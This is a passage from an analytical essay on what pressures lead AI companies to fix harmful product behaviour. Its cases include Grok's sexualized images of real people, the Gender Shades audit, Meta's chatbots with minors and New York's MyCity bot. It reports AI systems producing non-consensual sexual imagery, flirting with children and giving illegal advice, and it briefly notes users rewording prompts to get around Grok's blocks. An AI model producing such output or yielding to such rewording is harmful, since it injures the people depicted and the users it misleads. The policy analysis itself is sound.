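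Ayres and Braithwaite favored starting gently because persuasion is cheap and because punishing a company that was willing to comply can make it resentful and uncooperative. But they thought persuasion would work only if the company believed that the regulator could and would escalate to its most severe penalties. A letter costs the company almost nothing in itself. It affects the company's decision by making a later, larger loss more likely, so the same letter should have more effect coming from an authority that can stop the product than from one that can't.

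Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that escalating sanctions step by step is sometimes the wrong approach, because a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may need to go straight to its strongest sanctions. They also point out that companies break rules for reasons other than unwillingness, such as incompetence, which threats won't fix.

The first objection applies to fast-moving harms as well as catastrophic ones. If each enforcement step takes a month and the harmful feature earns money every day, a company that expects a warning letter first can keep the feature running until the regulator reaches a serious sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that regulators may skip steps in an emergency, but whether this works depends largely on the regulator recognizing the emergency early and the law allowing it to skip steps.

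### How AI developers differ from these firms

AI developers that run models on their own servers can change them for every user at once, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring in their cars. Delays in fixing these models should therefore be much shorter, and a long delay is harder to blame on logistics. This does not apply to models with published weights, because the developer cannot change copies that others have downloaded.

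Harmful behavior in an AI system can also bring in revenue, because it may be what some users want. An unguarded machine, by contrast, saves an employer money but doesn't lead anyone to buy the product. Flattery keeps people talking to a chatbot, and an image generator with few restrictions attracts people who dislike the restrictions elsewhere.

People harmed by an AI system often have less power over the company than workers have over their employer. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude image may never have used the product, so they can't cancel a subscription or go on strike. AI companies' staff may have more influence than staff in most industries, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them.

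Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether an AI developer has complied. OSHA inspectors check workplaces against written standards, and a security researcher can test whether a patch fixes a particular vulnerability. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request nine times and grant it the tenth, or refuse it in English and grant it in another language. A company can therefore get much of the credit for a fix by blocking only the examples that reporters published.

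### Five predictions for AI incidents

The research supports five predictions. None of them is certain to carry over to AI, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Companies fix cheap faults sooner than profitable ones.** Among harms with similar severity and publicity, the delay from public date to effective fix should be longer when the behavior brings in users or money. Equal delays would count against the cost-of-delay model.

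2. **Publicity works mainly through people who can impose a cost.** Coverage should bring faster fixes when customers, staff, gatekeepers or regulators take up the story. If press reports alone bring equally fast fixes for victims who have no hold over the company, Johnson's finding about unions does not carry over.

3. **A near and likely loss has more effect than a larger, distant one.** First actions should cluster shortly before deadlines and credible threats of removal, and years of litigation over large sums should often pass without a change to the product.

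4. **Exposing one company leads its rivals to act.** Developers with a similar product should correct the same fault before anyone names them. Outsiders could check this by testing the rivals before and after the story breaks, much as the audits of facial-analysis software compared companies that an earlier audit had named with others that it had not.

5. **Publicity without a specific demand often produces a partial fix.** Companies should respond with statements, new policies and narrow changes more often than with an effective fix. Retests that vary the original examples should then find more of the harm than retests that merely repeat them.

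## How can one tell which pressure produced a fix? The case of Grok's undressing images

Checking predictions like these requires knowing which pressure produced a fix. In the first two weeks of January 2026, journalists, researchers, regulators, governments and US senators objected that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. In the same period, xAI and its social network, X, announced two rounds of restrictions. Three months later, news reports revealed that Apple had also been pressing them privately.

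People could use Grok in several places, and the restrictions did not take effect in all of them at the same time. On X, users could tag the @Grok account in a post and get a public reply, or talk to Grok privately. Outside X, they could use the Grok app or Grok.com.

### Two weeks in January

On December 29, 2025, X opened Grok's image editing to anyone with an account. Previously, someone making a sexual fake had to find a tool, get a photo of the victim, generate the image and post it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that with Grok, a single public reply to someone's photo did all of this. Use rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

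Complaints began almost at once. A CNN report by Gold, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, describes a user objecting on January 1 that the feature worked on children. An xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. At about the same time, India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok. On January 5, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting UK users (Ofcom, 2026). On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

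On January 8 or 9 (reports differ, possibly because of time zones), @Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could create and edit images. The separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). At about the same time, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

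Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia did so on Sunday. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday. On Wednesday, January 14, California's attorney general announced another, and later that day X announced wider restrictions. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement. X said it had stopped all users from using the @Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, through the account or through Grok inside X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal."

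Some coverage conflated the two bans. The Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the editing ban as applying only where such images were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* separates a worldwide ban on altered photos from a country-by-country ban on generated images, which is closer to X's wording. The distinction matters because a worldwide ban and a local one point to different causes.

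### How many images Grok made

The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many sexualized images Grok had posted before and around the time of the paid limit. The newspaper's article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported both estimates. The newspaper took its total from a company that collects posts on X, then ran two AI models on a large batch of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH drew a random sample and scaled up the result.

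| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analyzed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. The CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualized, and 101 of those as probably showing children. The sampling error in the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. The error is proportionally larger for the images of children. Those 101 images scale up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

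The definitions matter more than the sampling. The CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear, which would include Musk's bikini picture. Neither method could establish whether the person shown had consented, and the trend may have started with adult performers asking Grok to sexualize their own photos. But even if a large fraction of the images were harmless, more than a million harmful ones would probably remain.

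A third set of figures is more useful for dating the fix because it covers the periods before and after. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal attire in 53% of the @Grok images collected between December 25 and January 1. The nonprofit's update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share had fallen below 10% by January 13–14.

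That makes January 13–14 the best available date for an effective fix of the @Grok account, although the fix was incomplete. Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of those, about 3% of the total, a user had asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and Grok had produced it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, which covers anyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for. Old images also stayed online, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up on January 15.

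### What Apple had been doing

Apple made no public comment during the controversy. In April 2026, NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to the three senators on January 30. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it at length. Apple wrote that it had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and had told their developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation. Apple rejected an update to the Grok app because the "changes didn't go far enough."

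The developers then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected the Grok submission and warned that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store." Apple approved a later version of Grok after the developers made more changes.

Apple's explicit threat of removal therefore concerned the Grok app and came after Apple was satisfied with X. The quoted passages don't give dates for the first contact, the two rejections or the approval. These events must all have happened by January 30, and probably after the complaints began around the new year, but the order of Apple's demands and X's public announcements is unknown.

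Anyone studying the case in February would have left out Apple, because it had kept quiet about its private demands. Google, payment firms and advertisers could also have made private demands, and their silence doesn't show that they did nothing.

### Which pressures came first

A pressure can't have caused a fix that came before it, so dates can rule some candidates out.

| Pressure | Date | Before the paid limit (January 8–9)? | Before the wider restrictions (January 14)? |
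|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and press reports | From late December | Yes | Yes |
| India's order to review Grok | About January 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ofcom's contact, with a January 9 deadline | January 5 | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission's order to keep documents | January 8 | Probably, by hours | Yes |
| Senators' letter to Apple and Google | About January 9 | Unclear | Yes |
| Blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia | January 10–11 | No | Yes |
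| Ofcom's formal investigation | January 12 | No | Yes |
| California's investigation | January 14 | No | By hours |
| Apple's demands | January, days unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table rules out the two national blocks and both formal investigations as causes of the paid limit. It doesn't rule out any of the pressures as a cause of the wider restrictions, but the California attorney general's announcement is an unlikely cause because X would have had to design, build and release the restrictions within hours. The AI Forensics figures also suggest that X had already restricted what Grok would produce before it told the public, since the share of images that were sexualized had fallen sharply by January 13–14. A paywall reduces the number of images, but it lowers that share only if paying users ask for sexualized images less often than other people do.

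X may have started earlier. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), from a company that sells AI-detection software, reported on January 6 that X seemed to be blocking certain prompts, though users were rewording them to get around the blocks. If that is right, X first acted no later than a day after Ofcom contacted it. The xAI employee promised tighter guardrails earlier still, before any regulator is known to have contacted the company. That promise suggests that complaints on X had reached the staff by New Year's Day.

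Companies can also react to pressure they see coming. X's lawyers must have known on January 5 that an unsatisfactory reply to Ofcom could lead to a formal investigation, so that prospect could have influenced the paid limit, even though Ofcom didn't open its investigation until three days after the limit.

The delay depends on the start date, as it did with Tay. Measured from December 31, the paid limit took eight or nine days and the effective fix on X took about two weeks. But *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a June 2025 post that showed Grok altering photos of real women and drew more than 27 million views. Measured from that post, the effective fix took about seven months.

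### Whether the fix matched the demand

If a company does exactly what one actor asked for and nobody else wanted, that actor probably influenced the decision. This test links the paid limit to almost no one. Ofcom had asked X to explain its protections, India wanted a review, and the European Commission wanted documents kept. None of them is known to have asked X to charge for the feature. The British government called the limit "an insult to victims of misogyny and sexual violence," according to heise online's *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok*.

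Still, the limit took effect almost exactly when X had to tell Ofcom what it was doing, and it gave the company something to report. That fits the expectation that first actions cluster just before deadlines. The limit also cost X little. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that verified users, a status X sells with its subscriptions, had made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterward. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability."

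A shortage of computing power could also explain why the company limited the feature to paying customers. Musk had been posting that heavy use was slowing Grok down and that the company was adding computers. A company in that position might restrict a free feature even if nobody had complained. The timing of the limit fits a response to Ofcom, but the limit itself fits both explanations equally well.

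The wider restrictions of January 14 match the public demands much better, since they covered the images people objected to. X banned edits of real people's photos everywhere, but banned newly generated images of real people in bikinis only where the law forbade them. Apple's guidelines prohibit offensive and sexual content regardless of national law, and victims object to such images wherever they live, so the local ban looks like a response to legal risk. It also fits Musk's statement in January that Grok's operating principle was "to obey the laws of any given country or state."

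That doesn't mean that letters or investigations caused the local ban. UK law already made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, and X's duty to protect UK users from illegal content had applied since March 2025, yet Grok was still posting such images in January. The change was in the chance that someone would enforce those laws. X's phrase "where it's illegal" was also vague, since many laws treat sharing an image and creating one differently. In the UK, creating such images or asking someone to create them became a crime only on February 6.

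The worldwide ban on edits went beyond what many countries' laws required, so local law can't fully explain it. X may have wanted to end the bad publicity or satisfy Apple. A single rule may also have been easier to build, because people in every country could see the public account's posts.

### What happened where the pressure was absent

The best test is often to compare a product that faced a pressure with a similar one that did not. The separate Grok service looks at first like an ideal comparison because it had the same developer in the same month, but the restrictions announced on January 14 did not apply to it. The Washington Times (2026) noted that X's statement did not mention the standalone site. AI Forensics found that Grok.com and the app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity. It analyzed 2,000 conversations on January 19, and an "overwhelming"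 majority showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private as of January 22.

UK law also treated the two products differently. Ofcom said on February 3, 2026 that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, such as X, but generally not images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the web. It therefore could not investigate Grok's standalone app and website for creating illegal images. X came under investigation and restricted Grok within days, while the standalone app and website kept producing the images. One would expect this difference if Ofcom's pressure had worked.

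The products also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Images from @Grok appeared in public, often below the victim's own post, where reporters and researchers could count them, while the standalone app made its images in private. Publicity alone would have led xAI to fix X first. Standalone Grok also faced official pressure in January. Ofcom was demanding answers from xAI as well, and did not announce the gap in its powers until February. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California was investigating xAI.

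Apple's role also fits the order in which the products changed. Apple had found both apps in breach, accepted the changes to X first, and kept rejecting the Grok app until xAI did more. Apple controls its app store but not websites, so sending the same requests to the iPhone app and Grok.com every day in late January could have isolated its influence. If the app had improved while the website stayed the same, that would have pointed strongly to Apple. The published tests can't show this because AI Forensics reported on the website and the app together.

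Comparing countries helps less. The ban on edits applied even in countries with no known investigation, so a country didn't need its own regulator to act to get that fix. The data are consistent with pressure from a few governments having produced the fix for everyone, but also with governments having made no difference to it.

The restrictions on X were also uneven. On January 15, *The Washington Times* found that free users could still alter pictures by clicking an edit button on the image, even though the @Grok account had told them a week earlier that they would have to pay. Anyone comparing products therefore has to test them, because a company may announce more restrictions than it has put in place.

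### What insiders and documents add

Insiders have explained why the companies didn't act sooner, but no one has publicly described the decisions of January 8 or January 14. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked with Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. A source told CNN that Musk had recently told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

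Apple's letter is the only published document in which someone who applied pressure describes how the developer reacted. Apple wrote it two weeks after the events, and senators could have checked it. But Apple had an interest in appearing firm, because the senators had warned that failing to act would undermine Apple's claims, in public and in court, that its store keeps users safe.

Some of the reporting gave Apple more credit than the letter supports. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls the company "the instigator of the changes," but by Apple's own account it contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. The quoted passages also don't show that Apple's contact preceded the paid limit, or even the restrictions of January 14. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*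 suggests that Apple's demands explain the paid limit, the editing ban and the local blocks. Without dates, matching Apple's first rejection to the paid limit and its approval of X to the January 14 restrictions is a guess. A paywall and a country-by-country ban would also be odd ways to comply with store rules that are the same for free and paying users.

Ofcom has records of its January exchange with X that might settle part of this question. When asked for them, Ofcom confirmed that they exist but explained that the law forbids disclosing them without the company's consent, with exceptions that did not apply (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom publicly called the January 14 restrictions "a welcome development" but did not claim to have caused them.

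### How much credit anyone can assign

Outside pressure as a whole very probably caused the restrictions on X. Staff had warned managers for months and millions of people had seen the problem in June, but neither led to an effective fix. xAI also had a commercial reason to leave Grok alone. Average daily downloads of its app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, though curiosity about the scandal may explain much of the rise. Within two weeks of an international outcry, X restricted the feature twice. The company might have been reacting to the surge in images itself, since Grok posted 14 times as many in the nine days from December 31 as in the nine days before, but concern about its servers alone would not explain why it singled out bikinis.

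Apple has the strongest claim of any single actor to have produced a fix, in its case to the Grok app. It named the fault, refused two submissions, threatened removal, and approved the app only after further changes. The investigations elsewhere might have led xAI to make some of those changes anyway, but probably not on Apple's schedule. It is less clear how much the changes achieved. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make revealing images of real people in the app after the January 14 announcement. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still producing sexualized images of people without their consent, though far fewer than in January.

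Ofcom's deadline is a plausible cause of the paid limit, and its investigation is a plausible contributor to the January 14 restrictions, but the evidence for both is mostly timing. The evidence that the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks contributed to those restrictions is similar. The blocks cut users off from Grok four days or less before the restrictions, but no insider or document connects them.

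Nobody can say how much each pressure contributed to the January 14 fix, and better dates would only partly help. The pressures influenced one another. Ofcom acted on reports of the images, Apple acted on complaints and news coverage, and the senators wrote to Apple, so publicity was partly responsible for whatever the others achieved. Some of the pressures may also have been redundant. Suppose Ofcom's investigation and Apple's demands were each enough to make X act. The usual test is whether the fix would have happened without a given pressure, and here it would have happened if either one had been absent, even though X might have done nothing if both had been.

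The companies' internal messages from January 5 to January 14 could show what worried their managers. Ofcom has legal powers to demand such information from X and has used them to gather evidence. But according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on October 14, and Ofcom had made no provisional finding.

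## Does publicity alone bring a fix?

Publicity about Grok's images drew in regulators, governments and Apple within days, so the case can't show what press coverage would have achieved by itself. A 2018 audit of facial-analysis software is closer to an experiment, because the researchers publicly named three companies and a later retest covered those three and two that the audit had left out.

### The Gender Shades audit

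The software takes a photograph of a face and classifies the person as a man or a woman. Companies sold it through APIs to other businesses, which built it into their own products. Errors on darker-skinned faces could go unnoticed because the usual sets of test photographs contained so few of them. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one such set and 86.2% of another. They built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament. About 45% of the people in it were women and about 46% had darker skin.

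In May 2017 the researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++, on the benchmark. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Following a practice from computer security, the researchers warned the companies before going public. They sent all three a version of the paper without the companies' names on December 19, 2017. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on February 9, 2018, and the researchers presented the results at a conference two weeks later.

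*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes an August 2018 retest that added Amazon and Kairos, a small facial recognition firm. In the table, the gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In 2018, all five companies' products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
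|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. These counts evidently start with the private warning in December, since Buolamwini presented IBM's new results when the study came out in February. IBM's release came two weeks after the *New York Times* article, and the other two came about four and a half months after it. Two weeks is very little time to retrain and test a model, so IBM had probably started work before the findings were public. The audit therefore tested how companies respond to a private warning when publicity is coming.

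There is fairly good evidence that the audit influenced the named companies. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. The improvement was also largest where the audit had found the worst errors. Error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, though the men's rates were already close to zero.

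The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Nobody had run the benchmark on their products in 2017, so they might have started out worse and improved just as much as the named companies. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the audit, and Amazon because police were using its product. Both companies therefore knew about the problem and had some reason to fix it, which would make the audit's effect on the named companies look smaller than it was. The named companies received both a private warning and bad press, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

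Six months after the story broke, Amazon still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 23%. This is some evidence against the prediction that exposing one company leads its rivals to act. That prediction was based on how workplace-safety press releases affected neighboring employers.

The retest also shows how much a reported error rate depends on who measures it. IBM rebuilt the benchmark from the published description and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The fix was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry's, on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for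 white ones, depending on the algorithm.

The companies' later decisions about these products had less to do with accuracy. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress passed a law on the technology. By then, civil rights groups, shareholders and legislators had been citing the audit in their campaigns for two years.

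### Google and Apple switch features off

Press reports about AI products rarely have a comparison group, so the best substitute is to compare several cases and look for pressures other than publicity.

| Case | Public date | First action | Effective fix | Other known pressure before the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | By February 21, 2024 | February 22, 2024 | Same day, by removing the function | None |
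| Apple's AI news summaries | About December 14, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | The software update that followed | Complaints from the BBC and press groups |
| Health answers in Google's AI Overviews | Before January 11, 2026 | By January 11, 2026 | Not established | None |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | April 26, 2025 | Before the public date | Not established | Warnings from Meta's staff |
| New York City's MyCity chatbot | March 29, 2024 | Soon afterward | By February 4, 2026, by removal | None |

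Google's pause on Gemini is the case in the table that comes closest to publicity alone. Google had launched the image generation feature three weeks earlier (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that users found that the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures, and that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". On Wednesday, February 21, Google's communications team conceded on X that the tool was "missing the mark" (quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*). The pause came the next day.

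An Indian minister also raised a possible breach of Indian law, but IANS (2024) reported this two days after the pause, and there is no sign that he spoke earlier. Google may have feared regulators anyway, but it did not need a public threat to switch the feature off.

Apple took about five weeks to suspend its error-prone AI news alerts. In mid-December 2024, its new software, which condensed several phone alerts into one, showed some iPhone users a false alert under the BBC's logo saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. On December 14, Willison (2024) noted a similar error, in which the software turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained in December, but according to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did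 not reply until January, when it promised an update that would make clear that AI had written the summaries.

That promise drew more criticism, and the errors continued. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists a false alert that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he had not yet played. Apple then disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, first in test versions of its next software update.

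Some of the delay was probably technical. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries, and if so, Apple could not simply change the model on a server. This doesn't explain why Apple ignored the BBC for weeks, or why it first offered a label. No regulator or court is known to have been involved. But the BBC was an unusual victim, because Apple's product was putting false news under the BBC's name, and the BBC could report every new mistake to a large audience.

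### Removing only the reported examples

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. *The Guardian* investigated their health advice and found some of it wrong or misleading. In *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, Gregory (2026) described bogus information on liver tests that experts called "dangerous". According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, the summaries gave numerical ranges for normal results. Normal ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity, so a patient with liver disease could wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

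Google removed the summaries for two searches, one for the normal range of liver blood tests and one for the normal range of liver function tests. *The Guardian* reported the removals on Sunday, January 11, and both summaries were still gone on Tuesday, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that Google had acted only on specific phrases. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* noted that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary.

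Changing a word or two in a search is a simple way to retest Google's fix, and the fix did not reliably pass. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context. It may have been making broader changes that outsiders could not see. On the visible evidence, though, publicity led Google to remove the examples in the newspaper but left much of the fault in place, as one would expect when a story contains embarrassing examples and no specific demand.

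### Meta's chatbots and children

Meta's case lasted much longer, and the company soon faced pressure from more than the press. After learning that Meta employees were worried about the company's chatbots, the *Wall Street Journal* held hundreds of test conversations with the bots over several months, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. On April 26, 2025, the *Journal* reported that some bots had engaged in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as children.

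By then Meta had already restricted sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors, TechSpot reported. It made the change after seeing the newspaper's findings, though it called the testing "manipulative". Within days of publication, 404 Media found that Instagram was also blocking minors from AI Studio, where people create chatbots and talk to them.

Senators then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on April 29 (U.S. Senate, 2025). On May 27, attorney general's offices from 28 states asked Meta whether sexual or romantic role-play was still available to under-18s and whether the company intended to stop it, requesting answers by June 10 (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

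Whatever Meta told them, its internal rules still allowed some of this behavior in the summer. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* describes a document of more than 200 pages, obtained by Reuters, that defined acceptable answers for the staff and contractors who trained the chatbots. The rules, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions in early August.

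Meta left unchanged other passages that Reuters had asked about. One rule in the document let a chatbot write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta did not comment on that example and declined to share the revised document, so outsiders could not check even the deletions.

Deleting the passages probably does not count as a fix, because the document guided training and editing it does not change a model that Meta has already trained. The first reported change to the chatbots after the Reuters story came on August 29, when Meta announced that it was training its systems to avoid flirtatious conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm or suicide. Meta also said it was temporarily limiting teenagers' access to some characters (Reuters, 2025). Those characters included "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder (2025), and Meta described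 the measures as "interim changes".

Publicity was no longer acting alone by then. These were the main events in the two weeks before the announcement:

- **August 15:** Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Meta, and complained that it had backed down "only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). On the same day Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, as PPC Land reported.
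- **August 18:** The Texas attorney general opened an investigation.
- **August 25:** A coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning them to stop harming children (Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025)).
- **August 28:** The nonprofit Common Sense Media (2025) published tests in which Meta AI had encouraged self-harm and eating disorders, and advised against anyone under 18 using it.

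The attorneys general's letter came four days before Meta's announcement, but so much else happened in the same fortnight that the timing is weak evidence of what prompted the changes. Their content is slightly better evidence. The letter and the Reuters story both focused on sexual conversations with children. The new limits on discussing self-harm match Common Sense Media's findings better, but those findings came out only one day before the announcement, which is too little time to plan such a change. Meta may have seen them earlier, or it may have decided to address several complaints at once.

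Meta announced the broadest restriction months later, on January 23, 2026. Teenagers would lose all access to its AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The parental controls Meta had previewed in October 2025 had still not arrived, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The restriction also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers, according to the Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

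Meta disclosed the decision quietly, by updating its October blog post, nine months after the *Wall Street Journal* story and days before a New Mexico trial over child safety on its platforms (Fortune, 2026). The trial date explains the timing better than anything in the press that month. Meta kept adding protections afterward. In July 2026 it announced alerts to parents about suicide risk (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). In October it let parents using its Meta AI app see the topics, though not the text, of their children's conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

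### The chatbot New York kept online

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On March 29, 2024, two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

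Four days later Mayor Eric Adams said that the bot would stay up while the city fixed it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) found that the city had added a more prominent warning against treating the bot's answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Adams's chief adviser compared the bot to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes in its early days. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) brought the story to a national audience that week, but the city still did not take the bot down.

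The city did improve some answers, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. Then in March 2025 it expanded the bot to cover city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot's responses were inconsistent that summer. The bot refused to answer a question about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors repeated it. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

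The city's technology office claimed that the bot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had left some questions out of the calculation, and that accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7% with them included. They also reported that 50 of 70 user ratings were negative. The ratings are weaker evidence about accuracy, because users had asked more than 2,200 questions and the few who rated an answer were probably unhappy with it. The audit mostly found refusals and inconsistency, so it is unclear how often the bot was still giving illegal advice by then.

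The city removed the bot only after a change of mayor. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, facing a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the original reporting and suggested cutting the bot as a possible way to save money. It was gone by February 4, 2026, more than 22 months after the first story.

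### What separates a quick response from none

Some companies acted before the story was published. IBM was probably already retraining its model, and Meta twice made a change after a reporter asked questions but before the article came out. A request for comment is like a security researcher's private warning with a publication deadline, and it also gives the company a chance to have its correction mentioned in the article. Measuring the delay from the publication date leaves out these early responses, so it can make publicity look slower or less effective than it is.

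How easy a fault is to demonstrate can't explain why some responses were much faster than others. Anyone could reproduce the faults in Gemini, AI Overviews and MyCity by typing a question, and readers did so with MyCity for days. Faults that are easy to demonstrate are probably more likely to get news coverage, though.

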